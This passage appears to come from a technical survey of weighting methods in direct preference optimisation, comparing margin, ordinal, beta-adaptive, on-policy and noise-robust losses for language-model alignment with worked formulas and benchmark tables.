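| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
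| DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Margin from the ratings | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Scaled by the ratings | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, equal match-ups | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random match-ups | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Equal match-ups raised accuracy by 8 points, mostly through gains on narrow-gap pairs, but lowered it on wide-gap pairs. Random match-ups did not change accuracy but produced better answers. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that training with equal match-ups overfits noisy weak preferences. The result favours emphasising wide gaps when the goal is a better policy, and is another case in which more accurate ranking did not lead to better answers.

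Unlike with the HelpSteer2-Preference reward models, the margin did better here than the scaled loss, by 7.6 points in win rate. This may be because a margin raises the target and lets the policy move further from the reference, while scaling doesn't change the target. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it may be biased towards methods that reproduce UltraFeedback's scores. Apart from the random version's lead, the AlpacaEval 2 differences are mostly within the uncertainty of about one point.

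A second experiment used 5,000 pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the match-ups. DPO-PoP with random match-ups won 62.2% of comparisons with DPO, while the margin from ratings won 56.9% of its comparisons with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the two methods scored 11.1 and 10.4 respectively, too close to rank them. DPO-PoP needs more annotation than the rating method because each match-up involves up to two prompts and four responses, and the researchers used twice as many match-ups as pairs.

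### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the numbers used in the margin and scaled losses are arbitrary. Neither method provides a basis for deciding whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a slight one, and a developer has to choose again whenever the rating scale changes.

Data in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) support the objection. The dataset has 40,476 samples rated on the same scale as HelpSteer2-Preference, and the researchers again left ties out of reward-model training. One contractor's annotators rated the general, science and coding pairs and most often called one response "better". Another contractor's annotators rated the multilingual pairs, and their ratings clustered around no difference. The multilingual prompts may have been easier, or the contractors may have trained their annotators differently.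 If the training explains the gap, a scaled loss would give multilingual pairs less weight because of who rated them.

The proposed alternative is ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the range of possible model margins into intervals, one for each rating, and learns the boundaries together with the reward model. If a rating's interval runs from a to b, its probability is

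P(rating) = sigmoid(b − m) − sigmoid(a − m)

and the loss is −log P(rating). Differentiating gives the push on the margin:

sigmoid(a − m) + sigmoid(b − m) − 1

For the strongest rating, b is infinite and the push becomes sigmoid(a − m), which is the margin loss with a learned margin. For the other ratings, the push is zero at the midpoint of the interval and negative above it. If "slightly better" covers margins from 0.5 to 2, a pair with that rating pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.77 when the margin is −1, and down with a weight of 0.66 when it is 3. A slight preference therefore trains the model toward a small margin, while the margin and scaled losses keep increasing it.

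If the model can place every training pair in its correct interval, scaling up all the rewards and boundaries together keeps lowering the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large boundaries. Their most successful version also makes the boundaries symmetric, so that the intervals for "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" mirror each other.

They trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. RM-Bench is a harder test of reward models. The soft-label method turns each rating into a probability chosen by hand.

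| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The symmetric ordinal loss had the best score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, which also included an asymmetric version and another threshold-based loss. Those two did no better on average than the margin loss, so learned thresholds alone do not guarantee an improvement. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in 7 of the 12 comparisons, too few to show that either is better.

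The main comparison leaves out the standard Bradley-Terry loss. It also trains every model for eight epochs, whereas Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models overfitted after one epoch on HelpSteer2-Preference. The ordinal loss is partly protected against overfitting because it stops widening the margin for all but the strongest ratings. Its lead might therefore shrink with shorter training.

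A separate test on one model does include the standard loss. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench and the standard one made 433. The average margin on those errors was 0.5 for the ordinal model and 3.8 for the standard one. Afsharrad and colleagues take this to mean that the ordinal model's errors are less confident, but the penalty on the boundaries may shrink all its rewards, including those for pairs it ranks correctly. Comparing each model's margin on errors with its typical margin would distinguish the two explanations.

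The ordinal model also predicted the ratings themselves better, coming within one level of the annotators' rating on 72.5% of 448 held-out pairs. With thresholds fitted after training, the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label models reached 48.7%. Shifting every training rating by one level barely changed the ordinal model's RewardBench accuracy, because the thresholds can move to offset a consistent bias. But the model uses the same thresholds for all annotators, so they can't fit two contractors who use the scale differently.

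## Weights that change as the model trains

A pair that the model misranks early in training may be easy by the end, but a weight based on the pair's rated gap stays the same. Several methods therefore compute weights from the model, using either its probabilities at every step or answers sampled from it before training begins. Some multiply a pair's loss by the weight, while others put the weight inside the sigmoid, where it acts as a change in beta.

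### What changing beta does

Let u be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so that the DPO margin m is beta × u. The loss pushes u upward with a strength of

beta × sigmoid(−beta × u)

If a share q of annotators prefer the chosen response, training under ideal conditions settles at

u = log(q / (1 − q)) / beta

| Beta | Push at u = −20 | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 20 | Final u for a 70% share |
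|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 16.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 4.2 |

Doubling beta doubles the push on each pair at the first step. Researchers usually describe a high beta as cautious, which fits later training, when the push fades sooner because the loss requires a smaller separation. A slight increase in beta strengthens the push on every pair with a margin below about 1.28 and weakens it on the rest. A constant multiplier outside the logarithm scales the push on every pair equally and doesn't change the separation at which it fades.

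### Beta-DPO

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that the best beta depends on the data. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, whose two responses tend to be close in quality. They then made a second dataset with wider gaps by keeping the chosen responses and having a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B write new rejected ones. With the 1.4B model, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% on the close pairs, but a higher beta helped on the pairs with wider gaps. The gap may not be the only cause, since the datasets also differ in who wrote the rejected responses.

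Beta-DPO adjusts beta for each batch as follows:

1. Compute each pair's margin M under the current policy, using a standard beta, usually 0.1.
2. Update a running average of the margins, M0, and their running standard deviation.
3. Keep 80% of the batch, drawn at random with chances that follow a bell curve centred on M0. Pairs with extremely wide margins and badly misranked pairs are the most likely to drop out.
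4. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on the remaining pairs with

beta = standard beta × [1 + a × (average M in the batch − M0)]

The constant a sets how strongly beta responds. The published algorithm does not specify whether gradients pass through beta.

M0 rises with the margins during training, so beta increases when a batch is easier than recent ones instead of climbing steadily. These changes are probably small. Filtering leaves 51 pairs from a batch of 64, and the average of 51 margins varies only about a seventh as much as a single margin. If single margins have a standard deviation of 1 and a is 0.6, beta typically moves by less than 10%. Every pair in a batch gets the same beta, so only the filter treats pairs individually.

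Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The table gives win rates in percent against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Changing beta only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filter only | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both | 30.2 | 57.1 |

For the 1.4B model, changing beta alone raised the win rate from 42.8% to 43.5%, and both parts together raised it to 48.7%. Changing beta alone added a point or less for the two smaller models and 3.7 points for the largest. That larger gain may be partly noise, because the 2.8B model's win rate moved between about 53% and 57% with no clear pattern when the researchers fixed M0 at six values between 0 and 10.

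In another test, dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients worked better than dropping the 20% with the smallest, or 10% from each end. Wu and colleagues suspect that many of the high-gradient pairs have flipped labels.

On AlpacaEval 2, beta-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-Instruct 8B from 40.4% to 43.4% and that of Mistral-Instruct 7B from 21.0% to 23.6%. Mistral's raw win rate, however, fell by 1.2 points. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports smaller AlpacaEval 2 gains from beta-DPO, at most 1.4 points over DPO. On Arena-Hard, the paper's Llama model gained 3.7 points and its Mistral model gained 0.4. The comparison of 20 variants covered under "Whether these methods improve alignment" also includes beta-DPO.

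### A separate beta for each pair

If close pairs need a lower beta than wide ones, it seems natural to give each pair its own beta. Wu and colleagues tried this by replacing the batch's average margin in the formula with each pair's margin. The table shows win rates on mixtures of their two datasets.

| Method | 10% wide-gap pairs | 40% wide-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2 | 29.2 |
| Beta for each pair | 49.2 | 16.8 |
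| Beta for each batch | 57.7 | 34.9 |

They attribute the failure to outliers, and the formula shows how outliers could cause it. A pair whose margin is more than 1/a below the average gets a negative beta, which trains the policy toward the rejected response. Rho, who developed Margin-Adaptive DPO, makes this objection and also criticises the batch version for using the same beta for easy and hard pairs.

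The code probably sets a lower limit on beta. Without one, fixing M0 at 10 would have made beta negative from the first batch for any a above 0.1, yet that run had one of the higher win rates. But a limit close to zero nearly removes badly misranked pairs from training by making their updates very small, whereas the lower beta was meant to make them larger. Easy pairs keep their wide margins while misranked pairs barely improve, which fits the researchers' finding that per-pair betas widen the spread of margins.

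A per-pair beta need not follow the margin. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, measure difficulty by having the model answer each maths problem 16 times and checking the answers. The chosen response is one of the model's own correct answers, or the dataset's solution if it never gets the problem right. The rejected response gives the model's most frequent wrong answer, and problems that it always solves drop out. The weight is

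w = 1 + a × (wrong / correct) / 16

where "wrong" and "correct" are numbers of answers. If no answer is correct, the weight is 1 + a × wrong / 16. The table uses their setting of a = 1 and assumes that all the wrong answers to a problem agree.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.06 |

Nearly all the extra weight goes to problems the model almost never solves. A problem it gets wrong half the time counts about the same as one it nearly always gets right.

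Ma and colleagues compute the weights once, before training, so no gradient passes through them and they do not change as the model improves. Each weight acts as a per-pair beta inside the sigmoid, giving the loss −log sigmoid(w × m). A pair with w = 2 gets twice the usual gradient at first, but once its unweighted margin m passes 0.88, it gets a smaller gradient than it would without the weight. The method therefore speeds up early learning on the hardest problems but targets a smaller final margin for them. In runs of an epoch or less, the faster start probably matters more.

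Ma and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 problems derived from the MATH dataset, using DPO and three other preference losses. On a test of 500 MATH problems, the weights raised accuracy in eight of the twelve comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 57.6%. These gains are weak evidence, because a score near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points and the paper gives no error bars. In a separate comparison, the model's own correct answers worked clearly better as chosen responses than the dataset's solutions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy the style of the dataset's solutions instead of the reasoning.

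Open-ended descriptions of pictures can't be checked the way maths answers can. DA-DPO, Qiu and colleagues' method for multimodal models, estimates each pair's difficulty from the scores of existing vision-language models and sets beta separately for each pair. Because these scores come from outside the policy, they avoid the feedback between margin and beta in the version Wu and colleagues tested.

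Beta is awkward for limiting the influence of easy pairs. Raising it for those pairs would make their updates shrink sooner but would strengthen the first updates, when easy pairs contribute most to the gradient. With a lower beta, the first updates would be weaker, but the pairs would keep affecting training until their responses were more widely separated. Comparing beta with a plain multiplier on the loss, using the same difficulty scores, would show which of the two effects helps.

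### Favouring responses the policy would write

WPO (weighted preference optimization) aims to use the current policy to make old data act more like on-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy has just generated. Most DPO datasets contain responses from other models, including some that the policy would hardly ever write. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, argue that pairs with such responses teach the policy little about its own behaviour.

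Their derivation starts by supposing that the policy keeps generating pairs of responses, and that training uses a pair only if it already appears in the dataset with a label. Each labeled pair would then appear in training in proportion to the product of the policy's probabilities for the two responses. Weighting the stored pairs by that product has the same effect without generating new responses.

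In practice the product is unusable, because whole responses have tiny and wildly different probabilities. Two responses with log-probabilities of −42 and −52 differ in probability by a factor of about 22,000. WPO therefore uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). If both responses are 100 tokens long, their weights are 0.66 and 0.59. This makes training manageable but is far from the thought experiment, in which the second response would almost never appear.

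The averages are biased low where many words would fit, because even the policy's own text has low token probabilities there. WPO corrects for this by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. This average is the sum of the squares of all the possible tokens' probabilities. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the sum is 0.5 and either token scores 1. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the sum is 0.82, so the likely token scores 1.1 and the unlikely one 0.12. The response's weight is the geometric mean of its tokens' scores.

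The pair's loss is then

w(chosen) × w(rejected) × −log sigmoid(m)

The code recomputes the weights at every step and treats them as constants. The weights do not depend on the margin, so a pair gets a high w if the policy is likely to generate both responses, whether the pair is easy or misranked. Difficulty still has an effect only through the usual sigmoid(−m).

Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with five random seeds per method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations in brackets. In the mixed setting, GPT-4 Turbo scored five responses from the starting model and one it wrote itself, and the researchers built pairs from those scores.

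| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B, other models' responses | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, other models' responses | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| Mistral-Base 7B, mixed | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, mixed | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) |

Llama's gain shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6 when most of the responses were its own, as one would expect if the weights correct for a mismatch between data and policy. Mistral's gain stayed at about 4 points, so the mismatch may not explain all of the improvement. Average MT-Bench scores hardly changed, though GPT-4 preferred WPO's answers to DPO's in 55 to 60% of direct comparisons. UltraFeedback has no pairs about safety, as the researchers point out, so the results concern helpfulness and instruction-following.

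The correction for uncertain wording matters about as much as the weighting itself. On Mistral with other models' responses, DPO scored 20.6%, uncorrected weights 22.0%, and the full method 24.4%. Adding the weights to other losses raised IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%, but SimPO only from 21.5% to 21.9%.

In a further test, weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than DPO in most settings. A policy seems to benefit from learning which of its own likely responses are bad, and it seems to matter less whether it would have written the good examples.

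Another possible reason is that the theorem on symmetric weights covers the full product but not the one-sided versions, because their weights depend on the label. Suppose w(A) = 0.8 and w(B) = 0.4. Weighting by the chosen response doubles the odds for A, which makes A more probable and can raise its weight again. Weighting by the rejected response halves the odds, so a 70% share for A becomes 54%, which holds back responses that the policy already favours. With one label per pair, this effect can arise only across similar pairs, and the researchers did not test it.

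### Combining quality with learning progress

*Omni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two weights to limit the influence of both noisy pairs and pairs the model has already learned. A later version, *Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps both weights.

The first factor measures quality. It is sigmoid(b × rated gap), the weight that OPTune uses, with scores from a strong judge or a reward model. The second measures learning progress:

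[1 − sigmoid(z − t)]^g

Here z is beta times the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' average log-probabilities per token, t is a fixed threshold and g is 3. This is focal loss's factor, adjusted for length and with the threshold replacing the reference model's own difference. Peng and colleagues used the threshold because the plain focal factor made training unstable by continually requiring wider margins on pairs that the reference model already separated well.

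The change also lets the weight differ between pairs from the first step, because z measures the policy's preference rather than how far the policy has moved from the reference.

The table shows the combined weight for four invented pairs, with t = 1 and b = 0.7.

| Pair | Quality factor | Progress factor | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated gap 3, hard (z = −1) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Rated gap 0.5, hard (z = −1) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
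| Rated gap 3, easy (z = 3) | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |
| Rated gap 0.5, easy (z = 3) | 0.59 | 0.002 | 0.0010 |

The progress factor affects the weights far more than the quality factor does. It differs by a factor of 400 between the hard and easy pairs, while the quality factor differs by at most a factor of 2 if the scores agree with the label. When the model misranks both, a likely near-tie still gets two thirds of the weight of a clear preference, so the quality factor gives only mild protection against noise.

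In the main text, Peng and colleagues derive the gradient only for the plain focal version, and they differentiate through the weight. If the final version is trained the same way, its gradient on hard pairs includes an extra term like the one in focal loss.

The third part of Omni-DPO is an extra term that pushes up the policy's probability for a highly rated chosen response when that probability falls below the reference model's. This term does not weight pairs against each other. The experiments removed one part at a time. Scores are win rates in percent for two versions of Llama 3 8B, and those on AlpacaEval 2 are length-controlled.

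| Version | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.5 | 15.9 | 43.7 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 19.4 | 23.4 | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| Omni-DPO | 23.8 | 23.9 | 47.2 | 37.3 |
| Without quality factor | 19.7 | 22.8 | 44.7 | 36.1 |
| Without progress factor | 22.1 | 21.4 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| Without length adjustment | 5.2 | 2.7 | 47.0 | 38.4 |
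| Without extra term | 22.4 | 23.3 | 46.2 | 37.6 |

Removing either factor lowers all four scores, by between 0.3 and 4.1 points. This is better evidence for the weights than a comparison with DPO, which also lacks the length adjustment and the extra term. But each version has only one score per benchmark, and no version removes both factors while keeping everything else. Peng and colleagues conclude that every part contributes, yet the Instruct model did slightly better on Arena-Hard without the length adjustment or the extra term. For the base model, the length adjustment matters far more than either weight.

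Omni-DPO also beat SimPO and DPO in mathematics. Averaged over eight tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.8 with Omni-DPO, 53.7 with SimPO and 51.6 with DPO. The 1.5B model scored 49.5, 45.7 and 42.1, in the same order. The published ablation covers only the chat models, so it is unclear how much of the gain in mathematics comes from the weights.

### Weights inside a response

Ordinary DPO computes its margin by adding up every token's log-ratio with equal weight, whether the token states the answer or only joins two clauses. OTPO instead takes its weights from optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. It matches tokens of the chosen response with tokens of the rejected one, so that meaningful differences between the responses count for more. A token's weight scales both its contribution to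 the margin and how strongly training pushes its probability up or down. Doubling every token's weight is equivalent to doubling beta, so a fair test has to keep the total weight constant or tune beta again.

GAW-PO, from October 2026, weights tokens by how well gradients align. Two gradients align when a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other, and they conflict when the step raises it. A token's weight therefore depends on how training on it changes the model's parameters, whereas matching by optimal transport compares the responses themselves. Alignment can change from one update to the next, so these weights could adapt as the model learns. But computing a separate full gradient for every token would take a lot of computation for a large model, so a faster approximation is important in practice.

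## Mislabelled pairs and true ties

Extra weight on hard pairs helps only if the model has something to learn from them. A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong, and then the extra weight trains the model harder on the mistake. A subtle pair with the right label gets the same gradient weight as an obvious pair with the wrong label if both have a margin of −2.

### How often labels are wrong

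The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators disagreed widely on 10% of pairs, and on another 22% their average rating was a tie. On MT-Bench, human judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If a share q of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q were the same for every pair, 80% agreement would imply that q is 89%, so about 11% of single labels would be for the less popular response. On the older test sets where disagreement limits a reward model's accuracy to 60 to 70%, 30 to 40% of single labels are for the less popular response.

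Many of these labels are probably honest minority opinions on close pairs. Researchers usually test remedies on a different kind of error. They flip a random 10 to 40% of the labels, including those on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

A label that contradicts the majority preference is weak evidence of a flip unless the majority is large. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random and the model's estimate of the share of annotators who prefer each response is exact. If 70% of annotators prefer A and the label favours B, the probability that the label was flipped is only 21%. That probability rises to 68% if 95% of annotators prefer A, and to 92% if 99% do. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that finding every flip from one annotation per pair requires margins of around log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs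 that is about 10, which corresponds to a preference of 99.995%.

### One wrong label in a hundred

Suppose a batch has 99 correctly labelled pairs and one mislabelled pair, and the better response is about equally clear in each. As the model learns from the 99, their margins rise to m. The model comes to prefer the better response in the mislabelled pair just as strongly, but because that pair's label is reversed, its margin falls to −m.

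| Margin of the correct pairs | Mislabelled pair's share of the weight, standard loss | Same share, focal loss with g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 7% | 69% |
| 4 | 36% | 99.8% |

Under the standard loss, a mislabelled pair has exp(m) times the weight of a correctly labelled one. Focal loss adds little weight to the mislabelled pair, but it removes nearly all the weight from the correctly labelled pairs that could offset it.

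A mislabelled pair's share of the gradient stops growing when the model memorizes the wrong label and the pair's margin turns positive. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the later phase of DPO, in which flipped labels account for more of the gradient and the policy tends to memorize them.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The simplest remedies treat every pair alike and need only one number, the share e of labels that are flipped. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It replaces each label with a target probability of 1 − e:

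loss = −(1 − e) × log sigmoid(m) − e × log sigmoid(−m)

The push on the margin is sigmoid(−m) − e. With e = 0.1, it reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and turns negative above that, so the margins of easy pairs stop growing. A mislabelled pair at a margin of −4 still gets a push of 0.88, compared with 0.98 when e = 0. Every pair gets the same soft label, whereas a teacher can supply a different one for each pair, as "Replacing the label with a teacher's distribution" explains.

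Robust DPO (rDPO), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

loss = [−(1 − e) × log sigmoid(m) + e × log sigmoid(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. The two corrections lead to very different solutions. The table assumes that 95% of annotators prefer the better response, 20% of labels are flipped at random, and training runs to completion under ideal conditions.

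| Loss | Model's final probability for the better response | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 95% | 2.94 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 77% | 1.21 |
| cDPO on flipped labels | 66% | 0.67 |
| rDPO on flipped labels | 95% | 2.94 |

Flipped labels already pull the model's predicted preference probabilities toward one half, and cDPO's label smoothing pulls them closer still. The smoothing limits overconfidence but does not undo the noise.

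The rDPO loss does correct for flipped labels on average, but it gives every pair, flipped or not, an extra push toward its recorded label. The total push is sigmoid(−m) + e / (1 − 2e), where m is the margin and e is the flip rate. The second term is the extra push, which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%, regardless of the margin. These extra pushes cancel only across similar pairs with conflicting labels, so nothing in the loss stops a model that can memorize individual pairs from widening their margins indefinitely. A developer also has to estimate e, whereas experimenters usually know it because they flipped the labels themselves.

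### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Luo and colleagues give each pair its own reliability w, between 0 and 1. The model's probability for the recorded label becomes

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

where p is sigmoid(m). At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and below 0.5 the update favours the response that the label rejected. Differentiating the logarithm gives

gradient weight = (2w − 1) × p × (1 − p) / [w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)]

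A modest drop in reliability greatly reduces the gradient weight of a misranked pair. At a margin of −2, lowering w from 1 to 0.8 cuts the weight from 0.88 to 0.23.

In the language-model version, training works as follows:

1. Run ordinary DPO for the first 7% of updates, because an untrained policy's margins contain no information about the labels.
2. Divide each pair's margin by a robust measure of the spread of the last 2,000 margins.
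3. Keep w at 1 if the result is above −0.85. Below that, lower w as the contradiction grows.
4. Update the policy with these weights.

A penalty on low reliability keeps w at exactly 1 for most pairs. With the language model settings, w never falls below 0.54, so the method can nearly cancel a pair's effect but never reverse it. The method does not need the flip rate, but it assumes that most labels are right and that the early policy already tends to favour the better response. The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.85 using validation loss from one run.

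They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three random seeds. A Skywork reward model compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates in percent. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate. PLC-DPO uses each pair's margin to estimate whether the pair is clean, flipped or tied, then blends the corresponding losses.

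| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

As expected from the calculation above, cDPO did worse than doing nothing, and rDPO recovered part of the lost performance. Surprisingly, in the last two rows, policies trained on flipped labels beat a policy trained on the original ones.

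### Noise correction or a general effect?

Finding wrong labels probably explains only part of the method's gain. At a flip rate of 30%, it lowered the weight of 30% of the flipped pairs and 13% of the others, which left about 26% of the pairs at full weight flipped. Going by DPO's scores, a drop from 30% to 26% should raise the win rate from 34.5 to about 37, but the method reached 55. The flipped pairs it down-weighted had the strongest contradictions and therefore the largest gradient weights, so lowering their weight helped more than their number suggests, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

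The PLC-DPO result points the same way. Its corrections fell on flipped pairs exactly at the chance rate, yet it won just as often. (Luo and colleagues reconstructed those corrections from the finished model, so the corrections made during training may have targeted flipped pairs more accurately.) Both methods also beat DPO without any flipped labels. Labelling errors already in UltraFeedback could explain that gain, but so could an effect unrelated to noise. Accuracy on clean held-out pairs was lower than DPO's at every flip rate, 61.2% against 65.3% at 30% flips, though accuracy tracked answer quality poorly in this experiment.

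The general effect looks more like faster training than like regularization that holds the policy back. On the original labels, DPO's win rate rose from 37.8 after one epoch to 50.0 after two, while Reliability-Weighted DPO had already reached 48.8 after one. Lowering the weight of pairs that contradict the policy lets it move further in the direction it has already taken, which helped in this setup. Flipping 30% of the labels still lowered the one-epoch score to 31.6, so noise mattered at that stage too. Assigning the same weights to randomly chosen pairs, and comparing with DPO at a lower beta or after more epochs, would separate the two explanations.

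The method corrects label noise when margins are informative. In a simulation where preferences followed a linear model and only clear preferences were flipped, it flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and 0.8% of the clean ones.

### Learning the weights

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) introduces PACMR-DPO, which trains a small network to set the weights. Its theory uses the fact that weighting A labels and B labels differently multiplies the odds of A over B by the ratio of the weights. If 95% of annotators prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 77% of the observed labels favour A, and counting A labels 5.7 times as heavily as B labels restores the solution that clean labels would give. The right ratio for a real pair is unknown, so the network learns one from the pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit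 rewards.

A network like this usually learns from a small set of trusted labels. PACMR-DPO replaces them with a consistency test:

1. Weight a training batch and take a trial step with the policy.
2. For a second batch, translate each prompt into Chinese and back, leaving the responses alone. Keep the pairs on which the trial policy gives one response at least a 60% chance.
3. Adjust the weight network so that the policy's preferences under the paraphrased prompts agree better with those under the originals.
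4. Recompute the weights and take the real step.

The method doesn't need a flip rate or clean labels, but it assumes that weights that make the policy more consistent also make it more correct. A policy that always prefers the longer response would pass the consistency test, because the responses do not change.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-5.1 compared 800 answers from each method with those of ordinary DPO. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points. Dr.DPO guards against worst-case noise. The "fixed" column shows results for a method that multiplies each pair's loss by sigmoid(m) instead of a learned weight.

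| Data and flip rate | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | Fixed | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | −21.9 | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Summaries, 30% | −24.4 | 41.4 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| Summaries, 40% | −14.8 | 41.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| Dialogue, 20% | −20.8 | 25.3 | 40.1 | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| Dialogue, 30% | −20.9 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 49.4 | 60.8 |
| Dialogue, 40% | −9.3 | 22.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

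The fixed rule accounts for most of the gain. If the code treats sigmoid(m) as a constant, the rule is the bell-shaped weight p(1 − p) from the discussion of *FocalPO*, and it needs no second network. Learning added 11 to 13 points in two of the six settings and 4 or fewer in the rest. With only one score per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The learned weights separated flipped from unflipped pairs on the summaries, averaging 0.33 for flipped pairs and 0.72 for unflipped ones at a flip rate of 20%. On dialogue at a flip rate of 40%, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, and the method performed about as well as Dr.DPO. This pattern fits noise correction better than any result in the Reliability-Weighted DPO experiment does.

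### Robust weights for tokens

Zhu and colleagues argue that a weight for a whole pair is too coarse, since a rejected response can contain correct steps and a chosen one can contain errors. They derive a weight for each token position that shrinks as the chance of a flip and the size of the token's gradient increase. PORT cannot observe the chance of a flip, and the gradients are expensive, so it uses a substitute. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in the batch, takes the rejected token's percentile minus the chosen token's at the same position, and sets

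weight = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × difference)

The idea is that an unexpectedly probable rejected token may indicate a wrong label. The difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it stands in for, so it explains about a fifth of that quantity's variance. Also, after two responses diverge, their tokens at a given position may be unrelated.

The difference lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, and PORT never gives a token less weight than ordinary DPO does. Its average effect is close to that of raising beta by 50%. Comparing PORT with DPO at that higher beta would show how much the variation between tokens adds.

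With 30% of the preference labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data flipped, an evaluation model rated 42% of the DPO policy's answers safe and 55% of PORT's. With 40% flipped, DPO scored 38%, beta-DPO 47% and PORT 53%. When flips were more likely on close pairs, which is nearer to real disagreement, DPO scored 38%, Dr.DPO 44% and PORT 49%. The GPT win rates are harder to trust because the Llama 2 7B results on AlpacaFarm, 56.8% for DPO and 67.6% for PORT, also appear for Anthropic's data, which suggests a reporting error. cDPO beat DPO on AlpacaFarm but not in the two experiments above, so its ranking depends on the setup.

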